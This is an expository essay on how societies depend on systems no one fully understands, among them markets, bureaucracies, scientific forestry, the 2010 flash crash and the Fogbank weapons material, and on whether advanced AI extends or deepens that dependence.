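# Society's dependence on systems no individual understands, and what advanced AI changes

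## What it means for a society to depend on systems no one understands

Modern societies run on systems that no single person understands from end to end. Markets, government offices, electricity grids and old software are the usual examples, and people have long lived with them, mostly without much worry. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent and unusual addition because even its developers cannot fully explain how it arrives at its results. People disagree about whether AI is just another such system or whether it removes something that made the others safe to rely on. The question is difficult partly because "no one understands it" can mean two different things.

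The best-known illustration is Read's (1958) *I, Pencil*, a short essay in which a pencil claims that nobody on earth knows how to make it. The cedar grows in northern California and Oregon, and a mill in San Leandro cuts it into slats. The graphite comes from Ceylon, and the factory mixes it with Mississippi clay and bakes it for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. The pencil also has six coats of lacquer, a brass ferrule with rings of black nickel, and an eraser whose working ingredient is made by reacting rape-seed oil with sulphur chloride. Each of these depends on other trades, including the makers of saws and rope, the cooks in the logging camps, and the men who poured concrete for the dam that powers the mill. Read counts millions of contributors, and thinks that even the president of the pencil company supplies only a tiny share of the know-how.

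Read's argument holds even without the coffee growers who supply the loggers. He expected the objection that counting them was a stretch, and he stood by his claim. But the chemist at the factory can't fell and season cedar, and the logger can't make lacquer. A patient hobbyist could no doubt make some sort of pencil, but nobody could make Read's pencil alone, much less the billion and a half that American factories produced each year.

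Read, who had founded the Foundation for Economic Education to argue for free markets, drew a political lesson: there is no "master mind" behind the pencil, so governments should leave people free to combine their skills. (The economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued that prices carry knowledge no planner could gather.) One can reject the lesson and keep the observation. The observation is that for every person there is some part of the pencil which that person does not understand. It does not follow that there is some part which no person understands, and in Read's account there is no such part. With U(x, y) for "person x understands part y", the two claims are:

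- No individual understands the whole: ∀x ∃y ¬U(x, y).
- No one understands some part: ∃y ∀x ¬U(x, y).

If no one understands some part of a system, then no one understands the whole. The reverse isn't true: no one understands everything that goes into making a pencil, but each part has someone who understands it. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the pencil's lacquer starts to peel, the company can call a lacquer chemist. If no one understood lacquer, the company could only try things until the peeling stopped, or do without lacquer.

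Understanding can be partial, as when a kiln operator knows that 1,850 degrees works but has no idea why. And because parts interact, a system can surprise people who each know their own piece of it well. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman stresses these interactions in his book *Overcomplicated* (2016), where he argues that technology has outgrown individual understanding, including that of the engineers who build it. The computer designer Danny Hillis makes a similar claim and says that the Enlightenment has given way to an "Entanglement". Read had already used a pencil to argue that no individual can hold a whole system in mind, so their claim is new only to the extent that some of the interactions are beyond everyone's understanding.

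### Six terms

Stating the dispute about AI more exactly takes a small vocabulary.

- Dependence is reliance on a system that people could give up only at a high cost, because no workable substitute is ready. A town depends on its water mains, since few households have a well to go back to.
- Opacity is the property of a system whose workings the people who use, run or oversee it cannot follow. An oil burner is opaque to the householder who sets the thermostat, though not to the engineer who services it.
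- Distributed understanding is knowledge of a system spread over many people, each of whom understands a part. The logger, the graphite miner and the factory chemist have it of the pencil.
- Legibility is the degree to which those who must govern a system can read and check it, often through simplified records and measures, a sense that the word owes largely to the political scientist James C. Scott. A land register makes a district legible to a tax office whose staff have never walked its fields.
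- Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down and may be unable to write down. A baker can tell by touch when dough has had enough kneading, and would struggle to put the test into a recipe.
- Institutional knowledge is what an organisation knows through its staff, routines and records, including the reasons for its practices. A water company has it as long as somebody, or some file, can explain why one particular valve must stay open in winter.

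Dependence and opacity don't always occur together. Pencils are opaque to most people in Read's sense, but those people could switch to pens tomorrow. A town depends heavily on its water mains, which are fairly easy to understand. The worry about AI concerns systems that are opaque and that people depend on heavily. It also concerns whether understanding spread across many people lasts over time, because tacit knowledge is lost when the people who have it leave, and institutional knowledge can also be lost if nobody keeps records.

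### Trusting experts one cannot check

Most people normally depend on systems they don't understand, and Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is often reasonable to accept this. He began with things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

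Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has evidence for some proposition p, and a layman, B, who has none. He argues that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, then B also has good reasons to believe p, even if B could not carry out the inquiry, judge its merits or follow A's explanation of it. B's reasons are unusual because they are evidence about A, namely that A has done the necessary work. Learning this about A does not make the case for p any stronger.

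A critic could reply that an expert's word is evidence for p. Hardwig responded in a footnote that if A and another expert, C, disagree, and B sides with A only because A is an expert, B's opinion adds no support to A's view. He thought that most of his argument would hold however one uses the word "evidence", as long as one grants that B's reasons depend on A's, and this seems right.

The alternative is to call B irrational. Hardwig rejected this because most beliefs in any complex culture would then be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Thinking everything through for oneself doesn't help either, because it would leave a person with cruder and less tested beliefs than deferring to others would.

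Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. According to William Bugg, one of the 99, building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places divided the work of measuring 300,000 events to find 47 of the right kind. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither kind of physicist could have built the equipment. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without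 having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no member does. The second description also fits Read's pencil makers.

This kind of trust is warranted only if B has grounds for thinking that the inquiry took place and the chain of deference ends in someone who has the evidence. The chain can be long, with B relying on C's opinion of A. B may also rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig noticed that such suspicions count for more when a layman raises them than when a fellow expert does, because experts can test each other's arguments and will detect a biased colleague. So the layman's trust rests in part on experts being able to check one another and actually doing so.

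Hardwig conceded that when the best experts disagree, a layman has no good way to choose between them and may have to suspend belief. He also conceded that careful people sometimes fall for impostors, and that a layman can check an expert only by consulting other experts, so he can refine his dependence on experts but can't end it.

Hardwig wrote about belief in propositions, so applying his argument to reliance on systems takes some care. Evidence that a system works is easier to get than an explanation of how it works. If a lift has run safely for thirty years, a passenger has good grounds for stepping in, even if no lift engineers are left. The chain of trust can therefore end in someone's tests and records, without anyone who can explain the system. But such a record is mainly evidence about the conditions under which it was compiled. An engineer who understands the cable and the brake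 can say something about how the lift would handle a load it has never carried.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Hardwig's layman knows that he is a layman, but experiments published in 2002 by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil suggest that people often don't realise how little they understand. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, by Wilson, describes the training, which used sample explanations of a crossbow to illustrate a 1, a 4 and a 7. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation with no gaps and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the later stages,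 in which participants were given a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer and then an expert's explanation, followed by a further rating.

After people tried to explain what they knew, their ratings of their own knowledge fell consistently for devices and natural phenomena, where explaining means giving a causal mechanism. Ratings fell little or not at all for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence would not explain this difference, because it should have lowered the ratings for capitals and recipes too.

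The basic effect has held up in later studies. Wilson lists studies that found it for political policies, economic and historical questions, and mental disorders, and *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports the same drop for policies in a much larger sample than earlier work had used. The effect also seems to spread, since Meyers et al. (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. In Wilson's own experiments, part of the drop remained a week later.

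The cause is less clear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works, for example, usually wants instructions for using it, not an explanation of radio waves. Another possible cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people are asked again. This may account for some individual changes, but it raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so it should not by itself lower the average for a whole set of items unless the experimenters had chosen items with high initial ratings.

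The explanation most relevant to dependence is that people fail to separate their own knowledge from what others know. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb invented phenomena, including a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, and told some volunteers that scientists understood them. Brown University (2016) reports that these volunteers rated their own understanding higher, though nobody had explained the phenomena to them. The effect was small and the ratings were low throughout. Still, it would help explain why people feel so comfortable living among opaque systems, since they seem to count a little of the experts' understanding as their own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that search engines and AI will strengthen the illusion by making answers easy to get. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the illusion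 itself.

Keil (2010) suggests in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists' understanding may be patchy in much the same way as laypeople's, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. Discovering one's ignorance also doesn't automatically produce the deference that Hardwig recommends. In the policy study, the researchers expected people who had just failed to explain a policy to be more open to a persuasive argument about it, but these people were less open.

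Asking staff how well they understand their organisation's systems is a poor way to find out whether the organisation understands them. It is better to ask staff to write down how the systems work.

### Three views of what AI changes, and five questions

On the extension view, AI adds to a familiar dependence on opaque systems without changing its nature. A contributor to Edge, an online magazine of essays, describes a morning spent relying on heating oil, porridge, buses and bank transfers. He understands almost nothing about them and is not at all troubled by this. He regards civilisation as a vast computer that people have lived inside for thousands of years, and digital AI as "just the latest step".

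People who hold the intensification view think AI weakens the safeguards that have made dependence on opaque systems tolerable. The man in the cottage can be calm about his burner because a heating engineer understands it, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called the present ignorance about how AI works unprecedented in the history of technology. They also worry that people will lose skills as AI takes over the work, and that the same system will be used in a great many places at once.

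A third possibility is that AI makes existing systems easier to understand. A model that can read an old program or a thousand pages of regulations and explain them correctly to the people in charge would reduce opacity that has built up over decades. This view could be right about some systems and one of the other views right about the rest.

Arguments about these views tend to stay general, and specific cases make progress easier. The same five questions are applied to each of the nine cases below, four without AI at their centre and five with it. The list is a working device and is not established in the literature. Most of the answers will be matters of degree, and they need a baseline for comparison. A bad answer for an AI system supports the intensification view only if the arrangement it replaces would have received a better one.

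1. Does someone understand each part? This is the line between the pencil and a real mystery, and it settles whether Hardwig's chain can end in a person with an explanation. If someone does, AI looks like an extension of the old division of labour. If there are parts that nobody understands, where formerly somebody did, that favours the intensification view. If AI explains a part that had become a mystery, that favours the third possibility.

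2. Can lost understanding be recovered? Experts retire and files go missing in any system. If a competent team could rebuild the knowledge from records, samples and experiments at a bearable cost, the loss is of a familiar kind and the extension view gains. The intensification view gains if there was never a human explanation to recover, or if the people who might have rebuilt it no longer have the training. AI could also do some of the recovering, which would count for the third possibility.

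3. Can people take over? It is not enough that a manual procedure exists on paper. There have to be people in practice, in sufficient numbers and with the tools to hand, who could keep the essential work going at a lower standard until the system is back. Where they exist, AI resembles other machinery with a fallback. Where using AI has worn the fallback away, the dependence has deepened. An AI that trained people to do the work would push the other way.

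4. Does the system need people to run? Read's millions take part because each gets something out of it, and the pencils stop if enough of them stop. People whose work a system needs are in a position to notice that something is wrong, to object, and in the last resort to refuse. As long as AI systems need them too, the extension view has a point in its favour. A system that could carry on without them would remove a check that markets and bureaucracies have always had, whatever their other faults.

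5. Do failures stay separate? If one graphite mine floods, a pencil maker can buy from another, and the lacquer is unaffected. Separate failures leave something standing from which to repair the rest, and they favour the extension view. If thousands of organisations rely on one model, or on a few that share the same weaknesses, a single fault can appear everywhere on the same day, and the organisations that might have helped are in trouble as well. That would favour the intensification view, unless the older system was already just as tightly coupled.

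## Markets and bureaucracies as systems no one understands

Markets and bureaucracies are the first of the nine cases, and people who hold the extension view rely on them more than on any other. Both let millions of strangers act together by discarding information. The price of a metal contains almost no information about the mines it came from, and a tax form records very little about the life of the person who fills it in. How comparable AI is to them depends on what information each system discards and whether anyone is in a position to notice.

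### Hayek's tin

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning on the grounds that no single mind has all the knowledge needed to run an economy. If one did, deciding how to use resources would be a matter of calculation. But much of this knowledge consists of temporary local facts. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek thought that statistics lose such facts because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

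Hayek then asks the reader to suppose that tin has become scarcer, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. He deliberately doesn't say which. A few people know what has happened and act on it, and the price rises. Other users, who don't know why, see the higher price and use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes more expensive, so people use less of those too, and then less of the substitutes' substitutes. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, although nobody ordered it and perhaps only a handful know the reason. Hayek calls this a marvel and compares a producer watching prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

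The price of tin works by leaving out information. A flooded mine and a new kind of solder can raise it by the same amount, so nobody can tell from the price alone which of them happened. This saves effort for someone deciding how much tin to buy this week. It is less helpful to a manufacturer considering rebuilding a plant around another metal, who would like to know whether the mine is flooded or exhausted. Hayek conceded that adjustments through prices are probably never perfect. His argument requires only that they be better than what a planning board could manage with its statistics.

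As with Read's pencil, each part still has someone who understands it. The price connects these people and leaves their knowledge where it was.

### Scott's forest

Officials who simplify can do more damage, because they have the power to change what they describe. The leading example in Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony from about 1765. Governments there wanted to know how much revenue their forests could yield each year, and they worried about a growing shortage of wood.

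Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt to measure forests carefully. His assistants walked abreast through a surveyed plot, carrying boxes of nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and put the right nail in every tree. They then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, contained at each size, and checked their results against real trees. Foresters could use tables built on these figures to estimate the stock and growth of a whole forest. The tables left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for tanning and medicine, and the grazing and kindling.

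Until then the foresters had only described the forest selectively, but now they changed it to match the description. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. The new forest was much easier to manage. A crew with little experience could work it by following a few rules, and the chief forester could track its state from the tables in his office.

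The peasants lost their grazing, food and medicines, but the scheme succeeded commercially for one generation of trees, which could mean eighty years. It reversed the decline in the wood supply, and foresters elsewhere copied it. Problems appeared with the second planting. One authority Scott quotes puts the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first spruces had apparently been drawing on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Clearing litter and dead wood had helped to thin that soil, and pests that specialised in spruce now had a forest full of it to feed on. Foresters responded by putting up nesting boxes for birds and raising ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after.

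Scott chose the forest as a parable for a book about failed schemes, so it can't show how often official simplification goes wrong. He accepts that nearly all analysis requires some abstraction. The forest differs from the tin market because the foresters removed what their tables had left out. A tin user who sees the price rise still has the workshop and knows how to run it. After the replanting, the plants and animals that had kept the soil in condition were largely gone, and the damage took about a century to show clearly.

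### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Markets can also go wrong, and much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already more than 4 per cent down on the day before, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. This account comes from the official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

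Their account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length, begins at 2:32 p.m. A mutual fund company wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall, and it set a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If V(t) is the number of contracts that changed hands in minute t, the program aimed to sell

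S(t) = 0.09 × V(t − 1).

At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market. Then the high-frequency traders began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, the trade publication FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Such trading raises volume without bringing in anyone who wants to keep the contracts, and the selling program's rule treated all volume alike.

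By 2:45:28 waiting orders to buy the E-mini had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the E-mini's price steadied and soon began to rise. Some individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had returned to sensible levels.

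The regulators issued preliminary findings on 18 May and their full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's page for its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Explaining about half an hour of trading had taken nearly five months, and the explanation drew objections the next day. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, pointed out that the fund made less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling while prices were rising. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit", although he too described the markets going into shock when the program started.

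CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but its figures are compatible with the regulators'. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, which leaves 40,000 for the recovery. The two sides disagree about what to compare the 35,000 with. According to a passage of the regulators' report reproduced in Mother Jones (2010), "fundamental" traders, who buy or sell to change what they hold, had a gap of some 30,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, when the sellers among them sold over 80,000 net and the buyers bought only about 50,000. The program was a small part of all trading but bigger than this gap. The gap seems the better measure of pressure on prices, since contracts that traders pass back and forth don't need a final buyer. But it doesn't show that the same program would have caused a crash on a calmer day.

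Later work has suggested more causes without settling on one. Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade, with the accounts on both sides and the time to the nearest second. They found that high-frequency traders responded to prices during the crash as they had on the previous three days. These traders and similar middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000 for long. The study isn't independent of the official account, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of it. Among the other researchers it cites, some found warning signs in the order flow hours earlier, and others argued that the usual link between futures and share prices may have broken down. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was arrested in April 2015 and later admitted to spoofing, which means placing orders he never meant to carry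 out. A judge gave him a year of home detention in January 2020. Reporting the sentence in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), the Los Angeles Times wrote only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

A market can be opaque even to people with nearly complete records of it. The selling program followed a one-line rule, and the high-frequency traders behaved as usual. The crash came from their interaction, and records of who traded what with whom are not enough to work out what would have happened if one of them had not traded.

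### The case for AI as one more such system

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi have made the fullest case for the extension view. They started from an internet joke that likens language models to shoggoths, the shapeless servants that rebel against their makers in a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023) replied that the monster is familiar, because markets and bureaucracies are similar and much older. With the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they made this an academic argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). Farrell and Shalizi developed it further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

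The argument starts from the premise that no one can take in an economy or a country in full detail. People who want to cooperate on a large scale therefore need what the 2026 essay calls coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a thing and drop the rest. Prices, census categories, election results and national income figures are all examples. Farrell and colleagues describe such representations as lossy, meaning that they are incomplete and selective and that nobody can recover the original from them. The tin price and the forest tables both fit this description.

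On their account, a large language model summarizes written culture much as prices summarize the economy. Its developers use an enormous body of writing to fit a statistical model of which words tend to follow which. The resulting summary loses detail, but people can use it by typing a request. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. People have long talked about markets and nations as if they had minds, and using a chatbot may likewise feel like talking to a mind.

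People have also long lived at the mercy of systems they can't understand. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell describes how markets and bureaucracies look to people who have lost a job to economic change or been put in the wrong official category. The 2026 essay gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, taken from the historian William Cronon. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers could tell they were losing out, but found it hard to explain how.

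If AI belongs to this family, societies already have experience living with such systems. Libel law and peer review developed around print, and deposit insurance and the SEC around markets. Farrell and colleagues add that these institutions worked unevenly and that people had to fight for them. They class AI with markets and bureaucracies but don't expect its effects to be minor, since those systems helped transform the world in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

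Some of AI's effects might make institutions easier to understand. People in large organisations often don't know what information their organisation already has. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the hypothetical example of papers in a Nebraska field office that would be valuable if someone combined them with statistics gathered in Florida. According to the essay, language models are likely to be good at combining information in this way, but the result would be another summary that leaves out some of the original information.

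### Where the comparison strains

One difficulty comes from Farrell himself, who wrote in 2023 that one can in principle follow the paper trail of a bureaucratic decision and make a fair guess at the reasons for it, whereas the way a language model weighs its inputs is "effectively incomprehensible". The 2026 essay adds that some of a model's internal summaries may correspond to no human concept. Officials who rely on the model then can't tell what it has filtered out, which makes it hard for them to compensate. By contrast, the foresters Scott described sorted trees into five sizes, and anyone who knew this could walk through the forest and list what the sizes left out. Farrell and Shalizi could point again to the Chicago farmers, who also struggled to describe what was hurting them, but a historian could explain the cause in a paragraph.

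A second concerns unusual cases. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, and so accept worse results in rare situations. The 2026 essay quotes the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that a government official uses a strange case to work out what the policy requires, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, possibly with great confidence. Prices and forms handle such cases no better, so when markets and bureaucracies cope with them, it is because a person at the counter works out what to do.

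*On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on Shalizi's blog Three-Toed Sloth, observes that older systems such as markets and bureaucracies not only take in the products of human intelligence but "actually run on human beings". The 2025 article makes a similar point, that markets and bureaucracies are possible only because people can perceive a changing world, revise their ideas about it and form new goals. This raises the question of how much of the analogy would hold if AI replaced the people inside these systems.

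Much of Hayek's argument about knowledge may still hold if AI programs make decisions that people now make. He wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot" because that person has the relevant information, but his argument doesn't obviously require a human. A program that watches a factory's stocks and bids for tin could fill that role, and many such programs with different information might form a good Hayekian market. If they were all copies of one model, though, they would tend to misread the same situation in the same way, and the price would combine fewer independent judgements.

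The bigger loss would be a check on power, because people inside a system can drag their feet, object or leave. Villagers near the Prussian and Saxon forests went on grazing animals and taking firewood despite the plan, and junior officials bend rules to fit local circumstances, sometimes for the better. Some enthusiasts for AI in government want to eliminate this kind of independence. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, looking forward to a time when managers say "jump" and up to millions of AI agents ask how high. A ministry run that way could produce the same forms and statistics as before, with nobody in it able to refuse an order. Jan Kulveit and colleagues have built a general theory of lost human influence on this kind of worry.

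Farrell and Shalizi's main answer is that AI can't replace a bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts imagine, because so much of the work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. During the Depression, for example, the American agency that ran public works had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately, and no optimisation could have determined the right balance. This is a good reason to think such choices are political, but a weaker reason to think machines won't make them, since officials also choose without a formula and a model could do the same. Farrell and Shalizi object that nobody would have a general way to measure how well the model had chosen, but this is also true of officials.

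They could add that language models depend on people too. Developers need text written by millions of people, tens of thousands of workers to rate the models' answers, and users who know what to ask. The raters can resign, which gives them some leverage for as long as developers need them, but resigning doesn't let people withdraw writing that is already in the training data.

Another answer is that current AI systems lack these capacities. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues judged AI to be "very far" from them, but saw no reason in principle why that should remain true. This answer gets weaker as AI systems take on longer tasks with less supervision.

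The best answer may be that human participation was never much of a safeguard. Under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. That bureaucracy was full of people who could have objected. Protection often has to come from outside the bureaucracy, through courts, regulators, elections and a free press. This seems right but incomplete, because people run those institutions too, and AI could also replace them there.

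One of the essay's authors asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the American federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive in 2026 and most of the jobs would go anyway. The essay doesn't quite draw the practical consequence. If Farrell and Shalizi are right that AI can't do this work, a government that dismisses experts because it expects AI to replace them loses their institutional knowledge and gets nothing in return.

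### The five questions

Most parts of a market have someone who understands them. This was less true of the forest, since nobody then fully understood the soil processes the spruces depended on, and Scott thinks nobody does now. People therefore relied on things no one understood long before AI, which supports the extension view. A language model does add something new, because the summary itself is obscure to the people who made it.

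People can recover some lost understanding, but slowly. Regulators used records to reconstruct the sequence of events in the flash crash, but did not establish an agreed cause. Bureaucracies keep files, which help if someone recorded the reasons for decisions. The foresters came to recognise much of what they had destroyed, but their attempts to replace it with nesting boxes and ant colonies had mixed results.

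People don't need to take over a traditional bureaucracy, because they already do its work. Markets have a cruder fallback, which is for governments to allocate materials by order. The American War Production Board did this in wartime, when it had to balance military against civilian needs. Hayek would have expected such orders to work less well than prices. Neither fallback could have helped in the fourteen seconds before the pause on 6 May, because no one could have stepped in that quickly. The exchange had prepared for such a moment with a rule that worked whether or not anyone knew the cause.

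Markets and bureaucracies have always needed people to run them, and this is what AI seems most likely to change about them. Electronic trading has already reduced that need. Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying, and when prices fell, the orders to buy almost disappeared. But people still owned what was being traded and had their own reasons to return to the market.

Failures in these systems are already poorly isolated from one another. In a mixed forest, a storm that brings down the old trees of one species will usually spare the others, but the foresters had planted only one. On 6 May the arbitrageurs, who keep prices in line on ordinary days, passed the fall from one market to the next. Such tight connections are central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Shared failures would therefore support the intensification view only if AI linked organisations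 more closely than this market, in which trouble with a single futures contract reached more than 300 securities within half an hour.

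## Fogbank: how the United States lost and recovered the knowledge of a weapons material

In 2007, American weapons engineers tried to make a material code-named Fogbank, which their predecessors had made in the 1980s, and got batches they couldn't use. The foresters of Prussia and Saxony had similarly learned what their tables left out only when the second planting did badly. Fogbank's composition and purpose are secret, but the history of how an organisation lost and recovered the ability to make it is largely public. The case is much smaller than a market or a ministry, and it is easier to follow because the approximate dates of the loss and the cost of the recovery are known.

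### Eight years to restart a product

Most of this account comes from *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Fogbank is an essential material in the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989, when the last W76 was complete, and the production facilities closed. In 1992 the United States stopped underground nuclear tests, and so stopped developing new, untested designs. The government decided instead to keep its old warheads for another 20 to 30 years by replacing ageing parts, so it needed Fogbank again.

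The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began work on the W76 in 2000. By then, the only old facility left was a small pilot plant. Few records of the manufacturing process existed, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. NNSA counted Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute that was easier to make.

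The new plant, the pilot plant and the substitute material did not go as planned. The new plant was the first manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The W76 programme manager had no authority to settle the dispute. The plant opened about a year after its target date of March 2005, which halved the time for practice. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and it later did less work than intended. NNSA dropped the substitute at the outset because the Navy preferred a material with a test record and computer simulations could not yet show that the substitute would perform identically. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, though it had already warned in a review of its work on another warhead, the W87, that this kind of reasoning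 often fails.

In March 2007 problems emerged in the final batches. NNSA launched an emergency effort, "Code Blue", but the first refurbished warhead still came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, of which NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the Texas plant that assembles the warheads on standby. The $92 million sometimes cited counts the $23 million twice. The overrun was about 2 per cent of the programme's estimated cost in 2009, though NNSA kept changing how it calculated that estimate. Some of the standby money kept the assembly technicians in practice, which nobody had done for the Fogbank makers in the 1990s.

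The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its existing warheads while it waited. Deliveries slipped further in 2009. But in a statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA denied that Fogbank was still the reason. NNSA said production had been succeeding since spring 2008.

### What the original makers had not known

"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (2009), an article in the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explains why the batches failed, which GAO's audit of the programme's management does not. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the article. Engineers had reconstructed the old process from historical records and carried it out in the new plant. Their product was purer than the original because the modern process removed a feedstock impurity that Fogbank needed to work. The original makers hadn't known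 that the impurity mattered, so they had never specified or controlled it. They had recorded similar failures during the original production, evidently without finding this cause.

Even if the original makers had recorded every ingredient and step they thought mattered, a new team could have followed the notes faithfully and still failed to make Fogbank. Interviewing every retired operator would have produced the same recipe. The records would have been enough only if the staff had also written down facts that seemed irrelevant, such as a full analysis of each delivery of feedstock.

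When Y-12 made Fogbank in the 1980s, there was a part of the process that nobody understood. The product still came out right as long as the supplies and methods stayed the same, so the people there had little reason to look further. They could reasonably have thought that, as with Read's pencil, somebody understood each part.

Some critics thought the story of lost knowledge was overblown. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's audit as showing that bad planning at NNSA mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded that restarting production had only required giving it some emphasis. Both groups had a political reason to play down the loss, since advocates of new warheads were using it to argue that the old ones could not be maintained. But GAO's dates largely support them, because the year's delay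 in opening the plant matches the year's delay in the programme almost exactly. The engineers would still have had to find the impurity, but with an extra year they might well have done so before anybody outside noticed.

### Tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of weapons

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, gave the standard account of why records fall short, which he summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering so that, for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn varies inversely with the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi thought that a skilled person relies on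 many details while attending to the whole, and that focusing on the details disrupts the performance, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers. Such skills pass from person to person by example, and are lost if a generation goes by without anyone practising them.

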